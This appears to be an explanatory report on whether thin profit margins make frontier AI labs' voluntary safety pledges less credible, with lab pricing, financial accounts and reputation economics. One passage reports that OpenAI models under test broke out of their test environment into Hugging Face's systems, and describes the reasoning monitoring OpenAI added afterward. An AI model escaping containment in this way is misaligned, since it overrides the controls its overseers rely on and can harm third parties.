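# Do thin profit margins make AI companies' voluntary safety commitments less credible?

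## What the question asks: safety pledges, profit margins and credibility

Frontier labs are the small group of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 these labs have publicly promised to test models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and, in some circumstances, hold a model back or stop building it. These safety commitments are voluntary, meaning that no law required them when the companies made them.

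The same companies spend heavily and compete hard on price, partly against open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them. This raises the worry that a lab earning little on its sales, or losing money overall, will drop a promise once it becomes expensive. A promise is credible if outsiders have reason to expect the company to keep it even when doing so hurts its business. A clean record is weak evidence of credibility, because any lab can honor a pledge to stop training at a danger threshold while its models are far below it.

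### What the labs have promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the US government. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits companies to "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. It also commits them to protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters), pay outsiders who report flaws, share information about risks, help users recognize AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The other two commitments cover research on societal risks and the use of AI on problems such as climate change. The text does not oblige a company to delay or withhold a model. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation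 covered the same issues.

The promises made in Seoul in May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia agreed to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in France. A safety framework is a lab's own policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or delays. According to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, the companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach if it explains the change in public.

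Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most rely on if-then commitments. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company may not release a model with "High" capability in an area such as biological weapons until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and for halting development in eight. In 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, judged that four leading labs had weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

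These promises have begun to overlap with legal requirements. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Anthropic now keeps one document for legal compliance and a separate voluntary policy that can go beyond the law. This report considers only the pledges, or parts of pledges, that companies are not legally required to keep.

### What each kind of pledge costs

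The pledges differ enormously in price, and lumping them together hides most of what matters about profit.

| Pledge | What the lab gives up | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing reports | Staff time, some secrecy | Number of models released |
| Testing before release | Specialists, computing time, some days or weeks | Number of models and of risks tested |
| Securing model weights | Security staff and equipment, easy access for researchers | Skill of the likely thief |
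| Reserving compute for safety work | Capacity that could train or serve models | Amount of work covered |
| Delaying a release | Sales, and customers who move to a rival | Length of the delay and what rivals release meanwhile |
| Pausing training | Progress on the next model and those after it | Length of the pause and whether rivals pause too |

Some of the cheap pledges bring companies nearly enough benefit to cover their cost. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen signatories on 30 indicators, using only what each company had disclosed by the end of 2024. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which buyers want to know anyway. The average score across all the pledges was 53 percent.

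Companies don't always keep even inexpensive commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed four of the original sixteen Seoul signatories (Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) as having no framework in late 2025, although writing one costs little. Four developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to open their models to testing before release, but by April 2024 three had yet to give the UK's AI safety institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The average score for weight security in the study by Wang and colleagues was 17 percent, and eleven companies got zero, although a company may have good security and good reasons not to describe it. Vague wording and the absence of any monitoring, rather than money, could explain many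 of these failures.

Safety work becomes more expensive when it requires computing power. In July 2026 OpenAI models under test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Experts put the computing cost of OpenAI's investigation at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then expanded its monitoring, in which automated systems read a model's reasoning and flag suspicious steps. It estimates that this adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it monitors, which is the computing used to run a model after or between rounds of training. That cost recurs for as long as the monitoring stays on.

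Delaying a release is expensive for a different reason: a frontier model does not stay at the frontier for long. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) reports that GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for about four months and that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. If rivals' release dates do not change, a model with a four-month lead loses a quarter of its best selling period when its release is delayed by a month. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that labs recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, so every week of delay shortens the time they have to do so. Ball was objecting to government limits on access, but the same reasoning applies when a lab waits by choice. This reasoning somewhat overstates the loss, since the lab keeps selling its older model in the meantime.

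A training pause affects more than a single product. The lab still has to pay for its staff and chips. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, or about $770 million a week. A pause would waste only part of that, because much of the capacity serves customers and a lab can give idle training chips other work, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it stopped some training for two weeks but kept smaller runs going. The lost time is harder to recover, because every later model may be delayed too.

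The cost of a delay or pause also depends on what other labs do, which is mostly not true of reports and tests. A security team costs about the same whether or not rivals have one. A three-month pause is a modest loss if every lab pauses, but possibly a disastrous one if only one lab does. Unilateral restraint means that one lab holds back while its rivals carry on, and a common rule is a limit that binds every lab.

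### Three measures of profit

"Profit margin" can refer to several measures, and a company can be profitable by one and unprofitable by another. For example, an invented lab called Larch sells $10 billion of AI services a year.

Running the models for customers costs Larch $6 billion. That leaves $4 billion, so its serving margin is 40 percent. Research, training, staff and other running costs come to another $7 billion, leaving Larch with a $3 billion operating loss and an operating margin of minus 30 percent. Interest and accounting charges add $2 billion more, for a net loss of $5 billion. Net loss makes headlines but is often the least informative of the three figures, because it can swing for reasons unrelated to the business. For example, a revaluation of investors' convertible rights reportedly made up half of OpenAI's net loss in the first half of 2025, and Sevilla and colleagues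 excluded it from their estimates.

Economists who study broken promises care about another quantity, the price premium, which is the price minus the cost of supplying one more unit. AI companies price their models by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. Suppose Larch charges $5 per million tokens and spends $3 to supply them. The premium is $2, which Larch loses for every million tokens its customers buy elsewhere instead. If every customer left, Larch would lose $4 billion a year in premiums. A company with a $5 billion net loss can therefore still lose a lot of money if its customers leave.

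### How low profit could weaken a promise

One possibility, the ability channel, is that a poor company cannot pay for the safeguard. Suppose Larch monitored all its customer traffic at OpenAI's 20 percent overhead. The bill would be $1.2 billion, and the serving margin would fall from 40 to 28 percent, which is unpleasant but bearable. A competitor with the same sales and a serving margin of 10 percent would owe $1.8 billion and lose money on every sale. But the ability to pay depends more on cash than on margins, and cash can come from investors. OpenAI has said it will not charge customers for its new monitoring, although it does not expect a profit before 2030, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026).

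The willingness channel concerns what a company loses if customers catch it breaking its word. A lab with a high premium loses a lot when those customers leave, while a lab selling at cost loses almost nothing. A thinner premium therefore clearly makes it more tempting to cut safeguards with a fixed cost, such as a security team. The effect on a pledge to delay is less clear, because a low premium reduces both the penalty for breaking the pledge and the gain from breaking it. A month without sales would cost Larch about $330 million in lost surplus, but its thin-margin competitor only about $80 million. The outcome may then depend less on the margin than on how many customers would leave, and for how long. All of this assumes that customers find out about the broken pledge and care about it.

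Larch must also raise at least $3 billion a year from outside, and its owners and lenders may not want to wait while it runs extra tests. This pressure depends on how much a lab needs to raise and on what terms, so a healthy serving margin does not remove it. Ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would discount the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Anthropic describes its trust, which has the power to elect directors, as a way to insulate its mission from shareholder pressure. These comments show that investors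 have a reason to put pressure on labs, but they are not evidence that any investor has done so.

### The rival explanation

Profit may have little to do with whether companies keep their safety commitments. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. That argument does not depend on thin margins. If Larch doubled its serving margin, it would lose more profit with each customer who left for a faster rival, so it might well be more tempted to hurry. Labs plainly have competitors in mind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". Bengio and colleagues also point out that much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on third parties, so even a profitable monopolist might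 spend too little on preventing it.

People often fail to separate the effect of thin margins from that of other market pressures. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom said that how long OpenAI's August 2026 safety measures lasted would depend partly on market pressure, The Next Web reported. That could mean fast rivals, poor earnings or impatient shareholders. Competition and thin margins are easy to confuse because competition is itself a cause of low margins. A cheap new rival pushes prices down and also speeds up the race between labs, so if labs with thin margins were found to break more promises, either the margins or the race could explain it.

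Separating the effect of low profit from that of rivalry requires cases in which the two do not move together. One is a rich company and a poor one in the same close race. If low profit is the main problem, the rich company should keep its expensive pledges more often, but if rivalry is, both should abandon them. Another is a lab whose finances change suddenly, through a large investment or a jump in costs, while its competitors' finances do not. Timing could also help, since pledges broken mostly around fundraising would suggest pressure from investors, which ought to be strongest then. A rule that bound every company would be especially informative. If rivalry is the main problem, even poor labs should find restraint much easier under such a rule, whereas if lack of money is, they should continue to skimp on safety.

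The scores compiled by Wang and colleagues allow a rough first comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both lose money, scored highest, at 83 and 80 percent. Nvidia and Apple, which are among the most profitable companies in the world, scored 50 and 13 percent. These results count against any simple claim that richer companies keep their word better. But Apple had signed only five months before the scoring cutoff, Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, and the scores measure disclosure. Most importantly, the 2023 pledges did not require anyone to delay a model or pause training, which are the steps that low profit and rivalry would each be expected to discourage most.

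## Prices and company accounts: how thin the margins are

It is only partly true that frontier labs have thin margins. Prices fell steeply in 2026, yet in the first half of the year Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying to run its models for customers. Its research, training, staff and other costs were slightly more than that remainder. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue, while Google and Meta can pay for AI with advertising revenue.

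### The price cuts of June to October 2026

AI companies charge one price for the tokens a customer sends in and a higher one for the tokens the model writes. They charge much less for cached input, which is text the model has already processed and the company has stored. The cached price matters a great deal for coding agents, models that work through a programming task in many steps. An agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, so nearly all the tokens it uses are cached.

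The list prices below are in dollars per million tokens and come from *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). The last column shows the cost, at those prices, of a hypothetical job in which an agent rereads 10 million cached tokens, reads 200,000 new ones and writes 100,000.

| Model | Price from (2026) | Input | Output | Cached input | Invented job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
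| GPT-5.6 Luna | June 26 | $1.00 | $6.00 | $0.10 | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 30 | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 | $0.36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26 | $5.00 | $30.00 | $0.50 | $9.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (three-month offer) | August 21 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.40 | $6.80 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 22 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 | $3.40 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 | $2.40 |
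| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $0.50 | $8.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 | $4.80 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 | $17.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $0.25 | $9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | April | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.0028 | $0.08 |

OpenAI announced Luna, its small model, in late June and cut its price by 80 percent five weeks later. By the end of September, the invented job cost 73 percent less on the newest Sol, OpenAI's mid-range model, than on the June version. Anthropic's cuts were smaller. It lowered the input and output prices of Opus by a fifth and left those of Fable, its most expensive public model, unchanged. But it also cut the cached price of both, so the invented job became about 44 percent cheaper on each. Real savings will differ because models vary in how many tokens they need for the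 same task.

Indexes of what customers actually pay fell by similar amounts. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that an index from the data company Silicon Data dropped 54 percent between late May and October, to less than $1 per million tokens. Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, recorded a 48 percent fall since late February in what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither index measures only price cuts. Silicon Data's index falls when customers move to cheaper models, and heavier use of cached tokens also lowers the average price. But Ramp's index covers only the two American labs, so customers leaving for open-weight models can't explain its fall.

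Total spending on AI still rose. On a Vercel service that passes developers' requests to many different models, the average token in October cost 43 percent of its April price, but customers spent more overall, according to Woolf. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent between the second and third quarters. In Ramp's data, however, business spending on tokens stayed flat in August and September while usage kept climbing, which Ramp had never seen before. If Ramp's customers are typical, the price cuts had by then begun to cancel out the growth in use.

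### Pressure from open-weight models

The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it and can keep the price well above cost. Any company with the hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition among these hosts pushes the price toward the cost of running it. The hosts also don't have to recover training costs.

Open-weight models are starting to overcome the objections that once kept businesses with the closed labs. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investor research firm Sacra, gives the example of Kimi K3, a very large model that the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released in July 2026. American hosts such as Fireworks run it within the United States and keep none of the customer's data. The coding company Cursor built its own model on an earlier Kimi, so its users don't have to deal with either Moonshot or Anthropic.

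DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, put the most visible pressure on prices. When OpenAI announced Luna in June, the invented job cost more than twenty times as much on Luna as on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Woolf points to a chart that OpenAI published with its July price cut, comparing models by quality and cost per task. Without the cut, Luna would have lost to V4 Pro, a larger DeepSeek model. By late September OpenAI charged less for input than DeepSeek had in April, but still more for output. Chinese companies had already fought a price war in 2024. After DeepSeek released a very cheap model that May, ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu soon cut their prices steeply or gave some models away.

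American customers were open to cheaper options. In June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called corporate concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Switching is also easy, since a developer can often try a rival model by changing one setting. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that billions of dollars of business spending can move between providers in a month when a new model comes out.

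The pressure is much weaker at the top of the range. The hypothetical job costs over a hundred times as much on Fable 5.1 as on V4 Flash, yet customers still buy Fable. About 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released since April, according to 许 in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, a Chinese-language account of a discussion among SemiAnalysis analysts. Customers evidently pay for the newest models even when cheaper ones would do many of the same jobs. This matters because the promises to delay or withhold a model apply mainly to the most capable models, whose list prices have been least affected by cheap rivals.

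### Lower costs or lower margins?

A price cut need not reduce a lab's margin if the model has also become cheaper to run. Both companies explained their September cuts this way. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing power than Opus 5 and that it was passing on the savings, while OpenAI credited improvements in caching and in how it runs its models (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). Woolf found no sign that either company had sacrificed quality to lower its prices.

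Efficiency is probably not the whole explanation. If it were, we wouldn't expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have released their cheaper models within hours of each other. The Luna cut in July is even harder to attribute to lower costs, because OpenAI was selling the same model at a fifth of the price it had announced five weeks earlier. Either OpenAI had found enormous savings in that time, or the first price was well above cost, or the company was willing to earn less to keep customers. Kharazian thinks the price war is reducing the labs' ability to profit from their models.

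Some invented costs show how much the answer matters. Suppose OpenAI spent 15 cents to process a million input tokens on Luna when it charged $1. Cutting the price to 20 cents would lower its serving margin from 85 to 25 percent and its price premium from 85 cents to 5 cents. It would then have to sell seventeen times as many tokens to earn the same total premium. If it had also cut its cost to 3 cents, the serving margin would still be 85 percent and the premium would be 17 cents, so it would need to sell five times as many tokens.

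So the premium on each token falls in either case, but the total premium a lab earns from a customer may not, because heavier use can make up for a lower price.

Anthropic has disclosed that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3.5 percent of third-quarter revenue (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The reduction is modest so far, but the quarter ended on September 30, when the cheaper Opus 5.5 had been out for only nine days. The fourth-quarter accounts will be a better guide to the effect of the price cuts.

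### What Anthropic's 85 percent margin measures

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the prospectus for its stock market listing, which also describes the ownership structure meant to protect its public purpose. Much of the coverage, including Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, focused on the company's 85 percent margin. That figure is a serving margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running the models for customers. It is not the share Anthropic keeps as profit, so it doesn't show that the company could easily pay for safety.

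*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion between January and June 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers. That leaves $13.9 billion, or 85 percent of revenue, before subtracting the cost of training models and most of the cost of employing people.

This margin is also very new. Anthropic's serving costs had risen 135 percent in a year, which puts them at about $1 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue in that half was $1.16 billion, so the serving margin was only around 12 percent. Over the following year, revenue grew fourteenfold, much faster than serving costs. The belief that AI labs made little on each sale was therefore correct in early 2025, at least for Anthropic.

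A company with a serving margin of 85 percent can cut its prices a lot and still cover the cost of serving. If Anthropic had charged half as much for the same tokens, at the same cost, its serving margin would still have been about 70 percent. But it would have lost more than $8 billion of revenue in six months, and given its other costs, it could not have sustained that for long.

The figure covers only the period before most of the price cuts. It is also an average, whereas the price premium depends on the cost of supplying one more token. Anthropic ran short of capacity in the third quarter and bought computing at short notice for well above its long-term contract prices, so an extra token probably cost more to supply than the average one. When a lab has spare capacity that it must pay for anyway, an extra token costs almost nothing to supply, and the premium is larger than the average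 suggests.

The SemiAnalysis discussion reported by 许 also gave a "compute margin" of 41 percent for Anthropic, which is easy to confuse with a similar figure. Subtracting all of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs, including those for training, leaves 45 percent of revenue for the first half of 2026 and 42 percent for the third quarter. This second measure is a reasonable guide to what the company has left for everything other than computing. 许 warns that neither measure is the company's net margin.

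### Why Anthropic still made an operating loss

The next table gives the rest of Anthropic's accounts for 2026, in billions of dollars. It draws on Sacra and Nolan, and on the first-half results in Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). Most of the first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
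| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating result | −0.6 | +2.2 | +2.5 |

The third row shows revenue per dollar spent on computing, including the cost of training new models as well as serving customers. Anthropic's figure was about 40 cents in early 2025, according to *Anthropic’s IPO* (Lorica, 2026). It passed $2 in the spring of 2026, the same quarter in which Anthropic made its $974 million operating profit.

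In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 percent but its computing bill rose by about 78 percent, and it went from a profit to a reported operating loss of $567 million. The company blamed the loss mainly on computing it had bought at short notice, which cost about $5 billion, more than eight times the revenue it gave up through lower prices and discounts. So although prices were falling fast, a shortage of computing capacity did more to shrink the margin.

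The adjusted figures leave out share-based pay and some donations to charity, including about $2 billion in the third quarter to match employees' gifts. By this measure, Anthropic earned $1.62 billion in the first half of the year, or 10 percent of revenue. Its margin was 19 percent in the second quarter and 15 percent in the third. Without the adjustments, it had an operating loss of about $0.7 billion in the first half. Share-based pay costs the owners by diluting their stakes, but it doesn't use money that could pay for testing or security. The adjusted figures are therefore a better guide to whether Anthropic can afford its safeguards, and cash flow is better still. In the first nine months of 2026, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

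Anthropic's net loss over those nine months was far larger, at $104 billion, but it is much less informative because $94 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar financing. A convertible note is a loan that the investor can exchange for shares. When the shares rise in value, so does the investor's right to them, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss to the company. Much of the net loss therefore reflects investors' growing confidence in Anthropic.

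### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI is in a much weaker position. The journalist Ed Zitron made its 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a summary by capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its operating loss at $20.92 billion, an operating margin of minus 160 percent. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI reportedly spent more than two dollars for each dollar of revenue, with revenue of about $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026).

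The latest figures suggest that revenue growth will not solve this problem quickly for OpenAI. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI disputes that its growth has stalled, describing it as rapid.

These losses don't show whether OpenAI makes money on the customers it serves. Like the invented lab Larch, it could earn a healthy margin on serving customers but spend far more than it earns there on research and training. Some of the SemiAnalysis analysts quoted by 许 expect OpenAI to keep having to compete on price for as long as Anthropic has the better models. They also think that serving its many free users lowers its margins. Others in the discussion think that OpenAI's sales force, long contracts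 and customers' habit of using several models will protect it.

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so they don't need to sell access to models to stay in business. Google can also build its Gemini models into products people already use, such as Search and Android. It designs its own AI chips, which Sacra expects can make its models cheaper to run. Google also profits when Anthropic does well, because it owns part of the company and Anthropic has agreed to pay it at least $121.3 billion for computing.

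Their wealth has limits. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans up to $205 billion in capital spending for the year and Meta up to $145 billion. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that the building boom has pushed both into negative free cash flow, so they spend more on operations and equipment than their businesses bring in. Even so, a delayed model puts a much smaller share of their income at risk than it does for Anthropic or OpenAI.

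### Compute contracts and cash reserves

Labs reserve computing capacity years before they know how much they will need. In an amended prospectus of November 2, Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion in future purchases and leases, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The total includes agreements made after the end of September. About half is due before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the twelve months from September 30. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

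At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts worth $13.8 billion in future revenue, about a fifth of what Anthropic owes its suppliers over the next year. Kahn reports that many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It has started offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

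The mismatch makes delay more expensive. If a lab rents capacity by the hour and loses customers because of a delayed release, its computing bill shrinks too. Under a contract that it cannot cancel, the bill stays the same and nearly all of the lost revenue comes out of profit. Tully found that Anthropic could not cancel about $441 billion, or 70 percent, of seven large computing deals worth $630 billion.

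The rest gives it some flexibility. For example, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing but can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to capefearadvisors. That would help little in a delay of a few weeks, because Anthropic would still have to pay $3.75 billion for the notice period. In a long pause, however, it could drop its most expensive capacity first.

Anthropic plans to replace expensive short-term computing with its own dedicated infrastructure, which it expects to be cheaper but which requires longer and less flexible spending commitments. If the plan works, its operating margin should improve, but more of its costs will continue whether or not it has a new model to sell. Delaying a model can therefore become more expensive even as a lab becomes more profitable.

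Cash makes all of this easier to bear. At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, plus $14.8 billion of available credit. Even with no revenue, the cash would have covered the next twelve months of commitments nearly twice over, though not payroll and other running costs as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, observes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had almost all of it. The November 19 stock market listing brought in about $81 billion more, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), though the prospectus had said that existing shareholders would sell some of the shares and keep those proceeds.

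Yet Mowshowitz also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic wants the industry to slow the development of the most advanced models but will not slow down alone. With this much in the bank, Anthropic could afford to stop for a while, so a shortage of money is probably not its main reason for refusing to act alone.

### What a delay would cost Anthropic

To estimate these effects roughly, suppose that Anthropic had postponed a model for safety reasons in the third quarter of 2026 and lost 10 percent of its revenue, or $1.7 billion, but that the customers came back afterward. A one-month setback would have had about the same effect, since quarterly revenue was growing by about $1.8 billion a month. The table shows the result in billions of dollars, both if none of Anthropic's costs fell and if it saved the average cost of serving the lost sales, 15 cents per dollar.

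| | Actual | Delay, no costs saved | Delay, serving costs saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Operating result | −0.6 | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| Adjusted operating result | +2.5 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| Cash and short-term investments | 131.9 | 130.2 | 130.5 |

The delay makes the operating loss about four times as large and removes at least half of the adjusted profit, but it uses only 1.3 percent of Anthropic's cash. The fixed contracts make only a limited difference, because serving costs are a small part of the price and saving them recovers only about $250 million.

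Under the same assumption, OpenAI would lose about $1 billion more, raising its quarterly loss from $10.9 billion to $11.9 billion. That is a smaller change, both in dollars and in proportion to its existing loss, but OpenAI's operations generate no spare cash to cover it. The company would have to draw on its reserves or ask investors for more money.

If the customers did not return, losing 10 percent of each quarter's revenue would cost Anthropic $6.8 billion a year, even if the company stopped growing. That is slightly more than the cash its operations generated in the first nine months of 2026. The loss would increase if the company kept growing. How many customers stay away depends largely on what rivals release in the meantime.

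Shareholders could lose far more than the company does. In October, news came out that Anthropic's revenue had grown by about 45 percent in a quarter, less than investors had hoped. The company's value implied by prediction markets then fell by roughly 4 percent, according to Mowshowitz, who thinks much of the slowdown was already priced in. Based on Anthropic's value of $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, a fall of that size would be $70 billion, about forty times the revenue lost in the example. Anthropic itself would lose no cash, but its owners would be poorer, as would the employees it pays partly in shares.

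## Economic theory of reputation: when profit makes a promise worth keeping

A lab's customers cannot check most of its safety promises before they buy. They can see how well a model writes code, but not how thoroughly the lab tested it or how well the lab guards the weights. Buyers of medicines and used cars have much the same problem, and since the early 1980s economists have studied when a seller will keep its word to such buyers without a court to enforce it. Their answer is that a seller stays honest only if the profit it would lose on future sales exceeds what it would save by cheating. This is the best theoretical case for the claim that low profit weakens promises.

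### Why honesty requires a premium

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models a seller that cares only about money. Buyers discover a product's quality by using it and immediately tell everyone else, so a firm that sells one bad batch loses all its future customers. This threat does not deter cheating if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product. The firm then earns nothing on future sales, so it loses nothing when customers leave, whereas cheating brings a quick profit. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for any quality they cannot verify. Good products therefore stay on the market only if their price is sufficiently above cost.

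*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) develops a similar theory and shows how large the premium must be. Suppose a careful version of a product costs $10 to make and a careless one $6, and buyers cannot tell them apart before buying. Cheating saves the firm $4 once. If the firm discounts future money by 10 percent between one sale and the next, a premium of 40 cents on every later sale is also worth $4 today. The price must therefore be at least $10.40 to remove the gain from cheating. The premium also repays the firm for selling good products at the price of bad ones while it built its reputation.

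The premium has to be larger if buyers might never notice the difference. An earlier working paper, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, mentions safety features as something buyers may be unable to judge even after purchase. If buyers have a one-in-five chance of noticing, the required premium in the example rises fivefold, to $2. A legal minimum standard lowers the required premium. If the worst product the law allowed cost $8 to make, cheating would save $2 instead of $4, and the premium would fall by half.

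### The condition for keeping a promise

Applied to a lab, this reasoning gives a simple condition. The lab does better by keeping its promise if:

saving from cheating < probability of detection × yearly premium ÷ discount rate

The saving is what the lab gains in a year by breaking its promise, such as the cost of the tests it skips. The probability of detection is the chance that customers learn of that year's breach and leave for good. The yearly premium is what those customers pay in a year minus the cost of serving them. The discount rate measures how much less the owners value money that arrives a year later. At a rate of 10 percent, a dollar a year forever is worth $10 today. The right-hand side is therefore the future business the lab can expect to lose by cheating. The condition is the same whether the lab cheats once or every year until customers find out.

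The following figures are invented. Suppose a lab could save $5 billion by dropping a safeguard, with a 20 percent chance of detection and a discount rate of 10 percent. If caught, it would permanently lose customers who spend $8 billion a year. At a serving margin of 85 percent, the lab earns a premium of $6.8 billion a year on those sales, worth $68 billion in today's money. The expected loss is therefore $13.6 billion, which is more than the saving, so the lab keeps its promise. If the serving margin were only 17 percent, the yearly premium would be $1.36 billion and the expected loss $2.72 billion, so the lab would do better by breaking its promise.

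The next table varies the other assumptions, still with a saving of $5 billion.

| Case | Yearly premium | Chance of detection | Discount rate | Expected loss from cheating | Keeps the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High premium | $6.8bn | 20% | 10% | $13.6bn | Yes |
| Low premium | $1.36bn | 20% | 10% | $2.7bn | No |
| Low premium, breaches easier to spot | $1.36bn | 50% | 10% | $6.8bn | Yes |
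| High premium, breaches harder to spot | $6.8bn | 5% | 10% | $3.4bn | No |
| High premium, impatient owners | $6.8bn | 20% | 30% | $4.5bn | No |
| Low premium, growing 5% a year | $1.36bn at first | 20% | 10% | $5.4bn | Yes |
| High premium, shrinking 20% a year | $6.8bn at first | 20% | 10% | $4.5bn | No |

A low premium weakens the promise, but a change in any of the other assumptions can outweigh that effect. The high-premium lab keeps its promise if the chance of detection is above about 7 percent, while the low-premium lab needs a chance of about 37 percent. Growth strengthens the promise because it gives the lab more future business to protect, as Klein and Leffler also point out. Customers' response matters just as much as the margin. If only a fifth of the high-premium lab's customers left after a breach, it would lose no more than the low-premium lab would if all its customers left.

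### Which margin counts

The premium in this theory is closest to the serving margin, not the operating margin. Klein and Leffler measure it as the amount by which price exceeds the costs a firm could recover if it stopped selling. A lab that loses a customer stops paying for the computing that served that customer, but it cannot recover what it spent on training the model.

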